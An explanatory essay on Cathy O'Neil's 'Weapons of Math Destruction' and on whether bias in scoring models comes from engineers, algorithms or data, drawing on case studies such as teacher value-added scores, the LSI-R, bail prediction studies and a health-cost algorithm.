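# Weapons of Math Destruction, and whether a model's bias comes from its engineers, its algorithm or its training data

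## How a scoring model is made, and what "bias" means

*Weapons of Math Destruction* is a 2016 book by the American mathematician Cathy O'Neil about scoring models, which are rules that take facts about a person and return a number that an employer, bank, court or school uses to decide something about that person. O'Neil calls a model a "weapon of math destruction" only if it is opaque, works at large scale and does damage. When a model disadvantages one group, people in public debate tend to blame either the engineer who built it, the algorithm inside it or the data behind it. Judging between these explanations requires some knowledge of how people build such models and some care with the words "algorithm" and "bias", because each has several meanings and part of the disagreement comes from people using different ones.

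### A hiring model from start to finish

Suppose a firm has 1,000 applicants for one kind of job, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. Half of each group would do the job well, which is 400 people in A and 100 in B, but the firm doesn't know which half. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes prediction as a way round this kind of missing information. The applicants have never worked for the firm, so it looks at how well similar people it hired earlier did the job. In this invented example, unlike in real cases, we know who would do well. A perfect model would pass those 400 applicants from A and 100 from B, and nobody else.

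The firm could write its rule by hand, giving, say, two points for a degree and one for each year of experience. That rule would already be a model. In machine learning, a computer instead derives the rule from records of past cases, but people still make many decisions before and after it does.

The people who build a scoring model first ask what the score is for. In *Algorithmic bias*, the philosophers Fazelpour and Danks (2021) use the example of a university that predicts applicants' "student success", which it might define as first-year grades. If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, using the prediction to award places or financial aid may hurt them, while using the same code to decide who gets extra support may help them.

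Next, somebody has to turn a vague aim into something a computer can count. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that there are usually many ways to define a "good" employee, that reasonable people disagree about them, and that each may affect legally protected groups differently. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a police force. Some officers make many arrests and others get on well with the neighbourhood, so a force that measures success by arrests will rank highly the applicants who resemble the officers who make the most arrests. The recorded outcome that a model predicts is called the label. It is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that nobody has measured. Suppose the hiring firm uses the rating that managers gave each employee after a year as a proxy for doing the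 job well.

The computer then needs training data, the past cases it will work from. Kleinberg and colleagues compare these data to a spreadsheet with a row for each person the firm has hired, one or more columns for the person's performance, and others for what was in the application. Somebody chooses which rows to include, but even a careful choice can't include performance records for people the firm turned down, because none exist. Fazelpour and Danks call this the selective labels problem.

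Somebody also chooses the features, which are the application columns the computer may use. The firm may build new features from existing ones, and it may exclude some, for instance because the law forbids their use. Excluding a column that records group membership does not remove the information, since other columns can act as proxies for it. Barocas and Selbst describe a company called Evolv, which built a tool to estimate how soon employees would quit. The distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors, but Evolv dropped it, knowing that this distance can correlate closely with race in segregated American cities.

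Finally, the computer needs an objective function, a formula for success to maximise or error to minimise. If *x* is a person's features, *y* is the label and *f* is a candidate rule, a loss function *J*(*f*(*x*), *y*) gives the penalty for predicting *f*(*x*) when the outcome was *y*. In the simplest version, the penalty is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The learning algorithm searches for the *f* with the lowest average penalty over the training data, and the *f* it ends up with is the model.

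Kleinberg and colleagues regard this search as the step in which human judgement matters least. If left-handed police officers have done as well as right-handed ones, the model gives handedness no weight, whatever the programmer thinks of left-handed people. If officers with degrees have done much better, a degree probably gets some weight. This view may slightly understate the role of human judgement. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) describe developers at the same stage trying several types of model and several settings, then keeping whichever does best on a measure they chose themselves. Both teams agree that developers should then test the model on cases they kept out of training. Without that test, nobody could tell whether a rule will hold for new applicants or merely fits the quirks of the old ones.

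The finished model gives each applicant a score, such as 0.63 for an estimated 63 per cent chance of a good rating. The firm needs a yes or a no, so it sets a cut-off. A lower cut-off lets through more good applicants and more bad ones. Errors should be worked out separately for each group, because the same number of errors can mean different error rates. For example, with a cut-off of 0.5 the firm might wrongly reject 40 of the 400 good applicants from A and 40 of the 100 from B. Those are error rates of 10 per cent and 40 per cent, so a good applicant from B is four times as likely to be wrongly rejected as one from A.

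Finally, the firm uses the score. A recruiter may follow it, ignore it or misread it, and Fazelpour and Danks point out that unjust decisions can come from a biased model in the hands of an unbiased person, or from an unbiased model in the hands of a biased person. The deployed system consists of the model, the recruiters, the managers and their procedures. Its decisions also produce next year's data, because the people the firm hires on the strength of their scores become new rows in the spreadsheet. This is a feedback loop, a process in which a model's output changes the data that people later use to judge or retrain it.

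### Three meanings of "algorithm"

In *Fuck the Algorithm*, the philosopher Stinson (2022) distinguishes three things people mean by "algorithm". Some mean a piece of mathematics or logic. Talk of bias is easy to dismiss in this sense because, as Stinson remarks, a logical operation such as "exclusive or" is not elitist. Others mean a whole computational system used in society. The title of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2019, is an example of this usage, since the bill's text covers automated decision systems such as facial recognition used by police. Computer scientists ordinarily mean something between the two, a finite set of rules for carrying out a task.

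Alphabetical order shows why the task matters. Mathematically it is just an ordering, and using it to split a queue at a conference registration desk is harmless. In 2020 Toronto-area school boards used it to assign pupils to online classes, and then could not hire teachers fast enough. Classes at the end of the alphabet got teachers last, so children whose surnames began with Z waited an extra two weeks for school to start. The overwhelming majority of them were Chinese-Canadian. Stinson found that in US census data from 2000, 6.8 per cent of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75 per cent of those who identified as white.

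Even the middle sense leaves two algorithms in the hiring firm: the learning algorithm, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "trainer", and the model that comes out of it, which they call the "screener". Fazelpour and Danks observe that discussions of algorithmic bias are nearly always about the model. So a journalist who calls an algorithm biased and a programmer who calls it neutral may not be contradicting each other, if one has the model in mind and the other the learning algorithm. (Whether a learning algorithm can itself be biased is a real dispute, and clearing up the words does not end it.)

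### Two meanings of "bias"

At its most neutral, Fazelpour and Danks write, algorithmic bias is a systematic departure from some norm. Everything then depends on the norm.

In statistics, the norm is the true value, and bias is the average value of an estimate minus that value. The term carries no moral judgement, since an estimate can be inaccurate without wronging anyone. Stinson imagines researchers who pin the sign-up sheet for a survey near the top of a noticeboard, so that mostly tall people sign it. If the average height is 210 cm in the sample and 170 cm in the population, the bias is 40 cm.

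Unfair bias systematically disadvantages some people on grounds that are "unreasonable or inappropriate", as Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum put it in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). The Toronto pupils' case fits this definition because they lost two weeks of school over the first letter of a surname.

Either kind of bias can occur without the other. Suppose every score in the hiring firm is 0.1 too high and the firm takes the 500 top scorers. The scores have a statistical bias, but the same 500 people get through as with correct scores. Now suppose the scores match the managers' ratings perfectly, but managers rate good workers from B lower than equally good workers from A. The model has no statistical bias relative to those ratings, but it still shuts out good applicants from B.

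This model does have a statistical bias when measured against actual performance. The Gradient's *What does it really mean for an algorithm to be biased?* makes this argument using the SAT, the American university admissions test. An SAT score is an unbiased measure of how well someone does on the SAT, and it can be biased only as a measure of something else, such as promise at university. Anyone who calls a score accurate therefore needs to say what it accurately measures.

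But some complaints about unfairness are not only about mistaken estimates. Women ran 5 per cent of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, and Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search for "CEO" should reflect that figure. Results that did so would be accurate, but Google has changed its results to show more women. Whether accurate results would have been unfair is a question about values, which better measurement would not answer.

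### Friedman and Nissenbaum's division of 1996

Twenty years before O'Neil's book, Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted unfair bias by its origin. Preexisting bias exists before the system does, either in society at large or in the individuals who design the software, whether or not they are aware of it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes technical bias as arising from technical constraints. Stinson finds this category something of a hodge-podge, since it includes screens too small to show every option, misused random-number generators, clumsy attempts to formalize a vague concept, and algorithms used in unsuitable settings. Emergent bias appears in use, typically some time after the design is complete, because knowledge has advanced or because the users differ from those the designers expected, as when a system gives written instructions to people who cannot read.

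At the hiring firm, the managers' prejudice against B would be preexisting bias. If the recruiter's screen had room for only twenty names and listed tied applicants alphabetically, that would be technical bias. If the firm built its model on warehouse staff and later used it to choose office staff, any new disadvantage to B would be emergent bias.

Real cases do not always fit one category. Street Bump, a smartphone app, detected bumps during car journeys and reported them to a central system for allocating road repairs. Wealthier neighbourhoods had more smartphones, so more reports came from them. One could call this preexisting bias, because the inequality was there already, or technical, because the app needed a certain kind of phone, or emergent, because the designers had misjudged who would use it. Stinson finds it hard to say which it is, and uses the case to argue that the division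 is too coarse for present purposes.

### Engineer, algorithm, data

The now popular division into biased people, biased algorithms and biased data has a different weakness. Stinson objects that it confuses where in a system a bias arises with who is responsible for it. "The data" answers the first question and "the engineer" mostly answers the second, so both answers can be correct, and neither settles the other. Street Bump's data were lopsided, for example, but that doesn't establish whether its designers were careless.

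Set against the stages of the hiring model, the three names overlap in some places and leave a gap in another.

| Stage | What the firm settles there | Usual suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What the score is for | Engineer |
| Label | Which record stands for "good employee" | Engineer for the choice, data for errors in the record |
| Data collection | Whose records go in | Data |
| Features | Which columns the learning algorithm may use | Engineer or data |
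| Objective function | What counts as an error, and how much | Engineer or algorithm |
| Training and testing | Which rule fits best | Algorithm |
| Cut-off | How high a score must be | Engineer |
| Use | Who acts on the score, and how | None of the three |

The person who decides what a model counts as an error may not be an engineer. Fazelpour and Danks note that developers often leave the choice of objective to whoever asked for the model, who may be a head of personnel who doesn't program. "Biased data" is an even less precise term, because it covers problems that need different remedies. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists the belief that data is the only source of bias among the field's persistent myths, and Suresh and Guttag give an example of how this belief misleads people who are trying to fix a model. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles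 more often than men's. Her data had too few women, so she adds pictures of women until the two sexes are equal in number, and the detector improves. A colleague, whose model is trained on human ratings of job candidates to predict their suitability, notices that it seldom picks women. He also collects many more records of women, but nothing changes, because the ratings he uses as labels reflect what the raters thought of women, and every new record comes with another such rating.

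## What O'Neil argues in Weapons of Math Destruction

O'Neil earned a doctorate in number theory at Harvard and taught mathematics at Barnard College in New York, then left to work as an analyst at the hedge fund D. E. Shaw. She had been there little more than a year when the markets crashed in 2008. O'Neil writes that mathematics had been her refuge from a messy world, and that she now saw mathematicians had helped cause the crash. After leaving finance, she became a data scientist at an e-commerce start-up and took part in the Occupy Wall Street protests of 2011. She came to think that the mistakes of finance were happening again in models that scored borrowers, job applicants, prisoners and teachers.

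### The argument

O'Neil tells stories more often than she lays out premises, but the argument of the book comes down to roughly five steps:

1. Whoever builds a model chooses the data that go into it and decides what counts as success.
2. People with different aims would choose differently, so a model expresses its builder's opinions as well as the facts.
3. Data about the past contain past prejudice, and a model trained on them will repeat it unless somebody steps in.
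4. If outsiders cannot see how a model works, if it scores a great many people and if a bad score does them serious harm, then its mistakes will hurt many people who have no means of correcting them.
5. Therefore nobody should trust such a model merely because it is mathematical, and whoever uses it should have to find out whom it harms and put that right.

The first two steps don't require a computer. In her 2017 essay *Why We Need Accountable Algorithms*, O'Neil applies them to the dinners she cooks for her family. Her data are the ingredients in the kitchen and the time she has to cook, and she counts a dinner as a success if the children eat their vegetables. She shapes the data by leaving out ramen noodles and sprinkles, and she chooses the definition of success. Her children would choose a different one, and the family would eat very different food. In the book, she imagines the North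 Korean government planning the same meals to keep everyone just above starvation as cheaply as possible. This is what she means by calling models "opinions embedded in mathematics".

The example supports the first two steps well but doesn't support the fourth, because children who dislike their dinner know who made it and can complain. O'Neil doesn't object to models in themselves, or even to crude ones. A smoke alarm predicts fires from a single variable, and she thinks that is usually enough.

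She asks three questions to tell a weapon of math destruction from a harmless model. Is the model opaque, or even invisible, to the people it scores? Does it work against their interests? Can it grow until so many institutions use it that it has nearly the force of law? She applies these tests loosely, so careful readers could disagree about whether a given model qualifies. She includes some small models because they might spread, some that show people their scores but hide the formula, and some that benefit many people but hurt many others.

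### Teachers, prisoners and baseball players

The book opens with IMPACT, a system for rating teachers that Michelle Rhee introduced in 2009, when she ran the schools of Washington, D.C. The district fired the lowest-scoring 2 per cent after the first year and another 206 teachers, about 5 per cent, after the second. One of the 206 was Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher with excellent reviews from her principal and from parents. Half of her rating came from a "value-added" score, which the consultancy Mathematica Policy Research had devised to measure how much a teacher contributed to pupils' progress.

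A value-added model predicts each pupil's test score from earlier results, with allowances for such things as poverty and learning disabilities. The teacher's score is the average gap between prediction and result:

value added = average of (actual score − predicted score)

O'Neil's main statistical complaint is that a class of 25 or 30 pupils is far too small for scoring a teacher. A child may do badly because of a bully, a house move or a brother in trouble with the police, and in a small class these effects don't cancel out. As an invented example, suppose that, for reasons unrelated to the teacher, pupils' scores vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average for *n* pupils then varies by 10/√*n*, which is 2 points for a class of 25. If teachers' real effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, the variance is 2² = 4 from chance and 1² = 1 from teaching.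 Only a fifth of the variation in teachers' scores then reflects teaching, and the correlation between a teacher's scores in two successive years would be about 0.2. With 2,500 pupils per teacher it would be about 0.96.

If teachers differed more than this, small classes would matter less. With real effects of 2 points instead of 1, the correlation between a teacher's scores from one year to the next would be 0.5. But in the case O'Neil describes, there was almost no correlation, according to a largely critical review, *Cathy O'Neil's Weapons of Math Destruction* (Collins, 2017). Collins agrees with her that the scores were little better than random.

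Chance errors are as likely to raise a teacher's score as to lower it, but Wysocki suspected an error that only lowered hers. Many of her pupils came from a school where 29 per cent of children had reached an "advanced" reading level, five times the district average, yet she found that many of them struggled with simple sentences. Newspapers later found high numbers of erasures on tests at 41 schools, including that one, which suggested that teachers had corrected their pupils' answers. A child who deserved 50 points might have arrived in Wysocki's class with 65. An accurate score of 55 a year later would then look like a loss of ten points, though the child had gained five. A district official called the erasures "suggestive" but not conclusive, and Wysocki's dismissal stood. A school in a wealthy part of Virginia hired her within days.

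Mathematica disputed much of this account. In *Beware Hyped Claims of WMD*, Resch (2016), who helped build the Washington model, points to five technical reports on it and to very similar program code that anyone can download. That is hard to reconcile with O'Neil's description of the model as a closely guarded corporate secret. But even if statisticians had access to the formula, it could still be opaque to the teachers whose jobs depended on it. Teachers had been asking for an explanation for years. When one of them, Sarah Bax, pressed an administrator for details, he told her after months of correspondence to wait for a forthcoming technical report.

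Resch also objects that value-added scores never decided anything alone. They made up 50 per cent of a rating and later 35 per cent, only about a fifth of teachers received a score, and district leaders would have noticed if the scores had consistently contradicted other measures, such as classroom observers' marks. According to Ravitch (2016), in *The Fallacy of VAM as One of Multiple Measures*, this was the most common defence O'Neil met on her book tour. But a score's weight can understate its influence. Suppose observers give every teacher between 85 and 90 out of 100, while value-added scores run from 0 to 100, and each counts for half. The observers' marks can then change a teacher's total by at most 2.5 points, while the value-added score can change it by 50. Resch does not answer the complaint about small classes.

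O'Neil's prison example is the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI–R), a questionnaire dating from 1995. At least 24 American states were using it when she wrote. Prisoners answer questions about their previous convictions and the part drugs played in the offence, but also about their first contact with the police and the criminal records of friends and relatives. According to O'Neil, statisticians gave more points to answers that correlate closely with reoffending, and the total puts a prisoner in a low, medium or high risk group. Rhode Island used the result only to choose prisoners for programmes meant to prevent reoffending, but judges in Idaho and Colorado used it to guide sentencing.

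She concedes that such models are "by many measures" an improvement, because they make sentences more consistent and less dependent on a judge's mood. But she objects that they penalise people for where they grew up. In New York, according to a civil liberties group she cites, black and Latino males aged 14 to 24 made up 4.7 per cent of the population and 40.6 per cent of the people whom police stopped and frisked. More than 90 per cent of those stopped were innocent. A question about early contact with the police therefore makes many people look dangerous because of what the police did. O'Neil adds that no judge would let a prosecutor bring up the criminal record of a defendant's brother, so it should not count towards a score either.

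Collins replies that O'Neil has misunderstood the courts. Such facts about a defendant's background are inadmissible when a court decides guilt, but judges routinely hear them at sentencing. This weakens O'Neil's legal analogy more than her moral complaint, because a defence lawyer usually describes a hard childhood in the hope of a shorter sentence, whereas on the LSI–R the same childhood may raise the risk score.

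O'Neil's example of a healthy model comes from baseball. In 1946 Lou Boudreau, who managed the Cleveland team, noticed that the great hitter Ted Williams usually sent the ball to right field. He moved his fielders to that side, and they caught more of Williams's hits. Teams now calculate such positions for nearly every player. Anyone can look up the statistics, and they record actual hits, balls and strikes, so the models have little need for proxies. New results arrive from about a dozen games a day, so statisticians soon find out where they went wrong. The models are also built to help teams win, which is what the players want.

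A baseball team can check its predictions against the next day's games, while the Washington school district, in O'Neil's telling, never found out whether the teachers it fired were bad ones. But baseball statistics also affect players' pay, and O'Neil jokes that some players dispute the valuations when their contracts come up. The public can see the raw numbers, but not necessarily how much weight a club gives them.

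| Model | Opaque? | Large scale? | Damaging? | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family dinner | No, the cook will explain it | No, one household | No | One person's judgement |
| Baseball statistics | Mostly not | Yes, across the major leagues | Little, apart from quarrels over pay | Calculations from past games |
| Teacher value-added scores | To teachers, yes; to statisticians, much less | About a fifth of Washington's teachers, and other districts | Yes, teachers lost their jobs | A formula fitted to past test results |
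| LSI–R | Largely, since prisoners rarely learn how answers become a score | Yes, at least 24 states | Yes, where it lengthens sentences | Questions that people wrote, with points based on past reoffending |

### Few of the cases need machine learning

In her 2017 essay O'Neil defines an algorithm as a system trained on historical data and optimised for some definition of success. Several of her own cases fit this definition poorly, including an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, whose first version used simple arithmetic. It assumed that everyone earned a steady income all year. Somebody who earned 26,000 dollars in the first six months and then lost their job would appear to have earned 500 dollars a week all year, and so to have claimed benefits dishonestly in the second half. The department had been sending 20,000 letters a year to people it suspected of receiving too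 much, and under the new system it sent 20,000 a month. The false assumption was in a rule that people had written, so biased training data could not be blamed.

The teacher scores and the LSI–R lie between hand-written rules and machine learning. People chose the form of each model, and statisticians used past records to set some of its numbers. Other companies, such as the lender ZestFinance, use machine learning in the fuller sense. ZestFinance searches for any clue to whether an applicant will repay, including whether the applicant uses capital letters correctly on the form.

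Collins sorts the cases differently, by what goes wrong. In Washington, somebody did the mathematics badly. In other cases, the mathematics works as its owner intends but harms other people. Sometimes people use a sound prediction without noticing that acting on it changes the outcome (a feedback loop). Car insurance in Florida probably belongs with the models that work as intended. Drivers there with clean records and poor credit paid on average $1,552 more than drivers with excellent credit and a conviction for drunk driving. Credit scores help to predict how well people drive, but also how they respond to a price rise, and Collins finds it unclear how much of the difference reflects risk. Better statistics would have helped the teachers in Washington, but would do little for these drivers if the insurer is simply charging what it can get.

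### Remedies, and O'Neil's views in 2026

O'Neil ends the book by asking people to build better values into their models, even when this means putting fairness ahead of profit. Her 2017 essay is more specific. She describes a child protection agency in California that could not investigate every call and wanted a model to choose among them. Somebody has to decide how many innocent families the agency may investigate to avoid missing one abused child. O'Neil thinks the public should settle such questions, and data scientists should translate the answers into code, then keep track of the errors and who suffers them. Because this costs money, a company that did it alone would lose out to its rivals, so she wants laws that bind them all.

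O'Neil also sees a role for professional bodies. In 2014 the American Statistical Association warned that value-added models typically measure correlation, not causation. She told Actuarial Review that people who build models have little power over their bosses, and that such a statement gives them something to point to when they object.

O'Neil now runs a firm that audits algorithms. In the May podcast *Let's Do the Science! Talking Algorithms with Cathy O'Neill*, Frazier and O'Neil (2026) discuss why the setting in which people use a system, as well as its code, determines whether it does harm, and how an audit can create a false sense of security.

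In her July interview, SuperDataScience's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On* (2026), O'Neil gives a revised list of what makes an algorithm frightening. It is secret, nobody in particular has the job of checking its results or answering for its mistakes, and people have no choice about being subject to it. She does not list complexity. She says that a flow chart or a simple regression can be just as bad, and that the risk scores that frighten her most are sometimes questionnaires with the points added up.

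This list improves on the 2016 criteria in one respect, because the inability to opt out describes the problem better than scale does. Scale worried O'Neil mainly because people have nowhere else to go when every bank or employer judges them by the same score. But a prisoner has nowhere else to go even if only one court uses the score. Unaccountability was not one of the three original criteria, though it was already prominent in Wysocki's story. The new list fits some newer worries less well. O'Neil told SuperDataScience that chatbots that encourage children to kill themselves are among the most terrifying algorithms, but few children are obliged to use a chatbot.

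### Compared with whom?

O'Neil chose the models in the book to illustrate a danger, so most of them are failures. These examples prove that models can do serious harm, but not that they do more harm than the principals, judges and loan officers who would otherwise decide. That comparison would require error rates for both the models and the people.

Collins, one of O'Neil's critics, asks whether a model should be judged against perfection or against the system it replaces, and complains that she describes the model's errors in detail but not those of the humans. O'Neil also gives little attention to the people a model helps. ZestFinance typically charged 60 per cent less than other payday lenders, but she concentrates on applicants who paid more because they spelled badly. Some of them probably still paid less than they would have elsewhere.

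Replying to O'Neil's 2017 essay, Caleb Watney of the R Street Institute, a think tank, cites evidence that facial features, body weight and football results can influence how people administer justice. He points to New Jersey, which introduced risk assessment software as part of a bail reform and saw its jail population fall by 20 per cent in six months. The reform included other changes, so the whole drop cannot be credited to the software, but Watney claims the reform would probably not have happened without it.

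The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that promotes the use of data, was harsher. In *Data Detractors Are Wrong*, Castro accuses O'Neil of blaming models for problems with deeper causes and of ignoring the good they do. Castro adds that programmers can change code in days or weeks, while social attitudes take decades, and that competition hurts unfair firms because a rival can profit from the good customers they reject. The competition argument may have some force for lenders, but it has none for courts, because a defendant who distrusts a court's risk score cannot take the case to a rival court. Watney observes that every harm in O'Neil's essay comes from a government body.

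### The bail study

The best-known attempt at a direct comparison concerns bail. American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and by law they must base that decision on what they expect the defendant to do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained a model to make that prediction and asked what would have happened if judges had followed it.

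Comparing the model with judges is difficult because there is no outcome to check when the model would release someone the judge jailed. This is called the selective labels problem. To get around it, Kleinberg and colleagues relied on cases being assigned to judges more or less at random. If, for example, a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80, the two groups of 100 should be alike. Researchers can then have the model pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 for jail. That leaves 80 released defendants in each group, all with known outcomes. If fewer of the model's 80 commit crimes than of the strict judge's 80, the model has chosen better.

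In a simulation of such a policy, Kleinberg and colleagues found that the model could cut crime by up to 24.8 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the jail population by 42.0 per cent without increasing crime. It could achieve reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, while also lowering the percentage of African-Americans and Hispanics in jail. The judges seem to have done worse partly because they treated details with no predictive value as meaningful.

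These are large gains, but they come from a simulation in which the model's ranking decides who goes to jail. Real judges might overrule it. They may also care about things the model was not built to predict, such as racial inequity or violent crime in particular, and a judge who accepts somewhat more crime overall in return for less violence has not necessarily made a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues raise this problem and try to deal with it. The UChicago Crime Lab (2024) had the same problem in a later study of New York judges, because researchers cannot observe what a judge is trying to achieve.

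Even so, other studies of New York find fault with the judges' decisions. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) compared release rates for white and Black defendants after allowing for differences in the risk of misconduct before trial. It attributes two-thirds of the gap to the judges' decisions and finds evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, which means using race as a clue to risk. The economist Ashesh Rambachan examined 758,027 pretrial decisions in the city and estimated that at least 32 per cent of judges decided in ways that no consistent weighing of costs and benefits would explain. However, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, replacing those judges with a model would not necessarily give better results.

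### Risk scores in use

New York City's courts routinely use a risk score, so its promised benefits can be checked in practice. Before a defendant's first hearing, staff of a non-profit agency score how likely the person is to return to court, from 0 to 25, and give the result to the judge, the prosecution and the defence. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, studied 251,917 such hearings from 2021 to 2023. In 88 per cent of them, the score led to a recommendation of release without conditions such as bail or supervision.

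Judges often did not follow the assessment's recommendations. When it recommended release, they released defendants in 83 per cent of misdemeanour cases, 51 per cent of nonviolent felonies and 30 per cent of violent felonies. The assessment recommended release at similar rates for Black (87 per cent), Hispanic (88 per cent) and white (85 per cent) defendants, but judges' decisions differed more between groups. Among people accused of violent felonies whom the assessment favoured for release, judges released 26 per cent of Black, 32 per cent of Hispanic and 43 per cent of white defendants. After adjusting for criminal history, housing and other differences, Goh and colleagues still found a gap of 9 percentage points between Black and white defendants.

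Here the score seems to have been even-handed and the judges' decisions uneven, the reverse of the usual story in O'Neil's book. But Goh and colleagues could not tell whether judges had looked at the score, so some of the agreement between its recommendations and their decisions may be coincidence. The evidence that the score works comes from defendants whom judges released. Of those with a favourable recommendation, 90 per cent attended every court date, but the defendants whom judges kept in jail might have done worse. New York law also requires judges to consider factors that the score leaves out.

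Results elsewhere vary with the tool. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* recounts an experiment in which Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave short descriptions of real defendants to 400 people recruited online. The recruits' pooled predictions were 62 per cent accurate, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. There is little reason to expect the gains in the bail study from a tool that is barely more accurate than untrained people. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* describes forecasts that influenced parole decisions in Pennsylvania and reduced both violent and nonviolent crime, as well as a biased tool at a prison in upstate New York that led to wrongful refusals of parole.

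A hiring model might do better than the recruiters whose decisions it learned from if those recruiters are inconsistent as well as prejudiced. Inconsistent recruiters will sometimes let through a candidate of the kind they usually reject, so the records will show how such candidates perform. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* shows formally that the more inconsistent the recruiters are, the more of their bias a model can remove, though removing all of it would take extreme conditions.

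### What O'Neil can reply

O'Neil's most direct answer is that she also wants models compared with human judgement. When a listener asked whether people hold AI to a higher standard than humans, she told SuperDataScience that she favoured measuring both. She thinks an institution should run the old process and the new one side by side before it switches, and in her experience many never do. She says Washington did not test its teacher scores against earlier evaluations, partly because people could not agree on which of those was best. On this view, the institutions that bought the models are at fault for the missing comparison. This is a fair reply to the charge that she wants to go back to human judgement, but it does not excuse the book for giving so little space to the comparisons that were possible.

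Some of her objections would stand even if the comparison favoured the model. She thinks a relative's criminal record should not affect a person's sentence, even if including it improved the predictions. The bail study cannot resolve this objection, because it measures how many crimes and jailings a policy produces, not which facts a court may fairly hold against someone.

Sharing a model also changes who bears the errors. Suppose five lenders decide independently and each wrongly rejects 20 per cent of reliable borrowers. The chance that all five reject the same reliable borrower is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. Now suppose all five adopt one model that wrongly rejects only 10 per cent. Each lender makes half as many mistakes, but they all make the same ones, so 1 reliable borrower in 10 cannot get a loan from any of them. The real contrast is smaller because lenders are never fully independent.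 Collins, who dislikes much of the book, grants O'Neil's point that the old system, for all its flaws, may have given people more chances to find someone who judged them correctly.

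## Bias from the designers' choices

O'Neil's argument begins with the choices that go into a model, which can do harm even if the builders have no prejudice and their records are accurate. Builders can't avoid these choices, but they often make them by accepting whatever is usual.

### Choosing the question

Some projects are flawed because of the question their designers chose. Stinson describes a 2016 study by Wu and Zhang, who trained a model to predict "criminality" from the shape of people's faces. Their data were identity photographs of convicts and of people they presumed not to be criminals. The model reportedly recognised nearly all the convicts, but it also labelled more than half of the others as convicts. Better accuracy would hardly have fixed the flaw, because police and courts decide who becomes a convict, and a link between faces and convictions may only reflect how they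 treat people who look a certain way.

More often, builders replace a hard question with an easier one. Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses more help, such as dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so a health system would like to give them to the patients who would gain most. Finding those patients would require knowing how each one would fare with and without the programme, so health systems assume instead that the patients with the greatest needs will gain most. Developers of commercial scoring tools have usually used the cost of a patient's care in the coming year as a stand-in for need.

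### Predicting cost in place of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) provides the main evidence on what this choice does. Companies rarely let outsiders examine such tools, but these researchers had one tool's inputs and scores, along with records of what later happened to the patients. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

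The sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients whom a large academic hospital treated between 2013 and 2015. The tool predicted each patient's costs from the previous year's insurance claims, and its makers had left out race. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider the programme for patients above the 55th.

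At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes and higher blood pressure than white patients with the same scores, so the gap did not come merely from the way doctors recorded diagnoses.

Yet the tool predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The problem was that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes all reduce the care these patients receive. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist appointments,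 but more emergency visits and dialysis.

A model that predicts cost accurately can still miss differences in illness. As a hypothetical example, suppose that each chronic condition leads to $3,000 of spending for a white patient and $2,400 for a Black patient. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five will both cost $12,000, so a perfect predictor of cost will give them the same score.

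Obermeyer and colleagues tested the effect of the label by training three new models on the same patients and changing only the outcome to predict. They then looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3 per cent.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3 per cent | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
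| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. That group accounted for less of the total spending, so a health system that mainly wanted to find expensive patients might still prefer the cost label. But these programmes reduce costs mostly by preventing emergencies, so avoidable cost is a better label than total cost even if the only goal is to save money.

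The larger change given in the study's abstract, from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, comes from a simulation rather than from a new label. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the white and Black patients at the margin were equally ill. To do this, they used records of the illnesses patients turned out to have, information that isn't available when a model makes its predictions.

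Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 per cent.

When the researchers approached the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own data for 3,695,943 patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients. The company and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Because they kept the same patients, features and training process, the result is unusually good evidence that the label caused most of the bias.

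The designers chose to use records of spending as a measure of illness. One could still blame the data because it reflects how little American health care spends on Black patients, but the records were accurate about spending.

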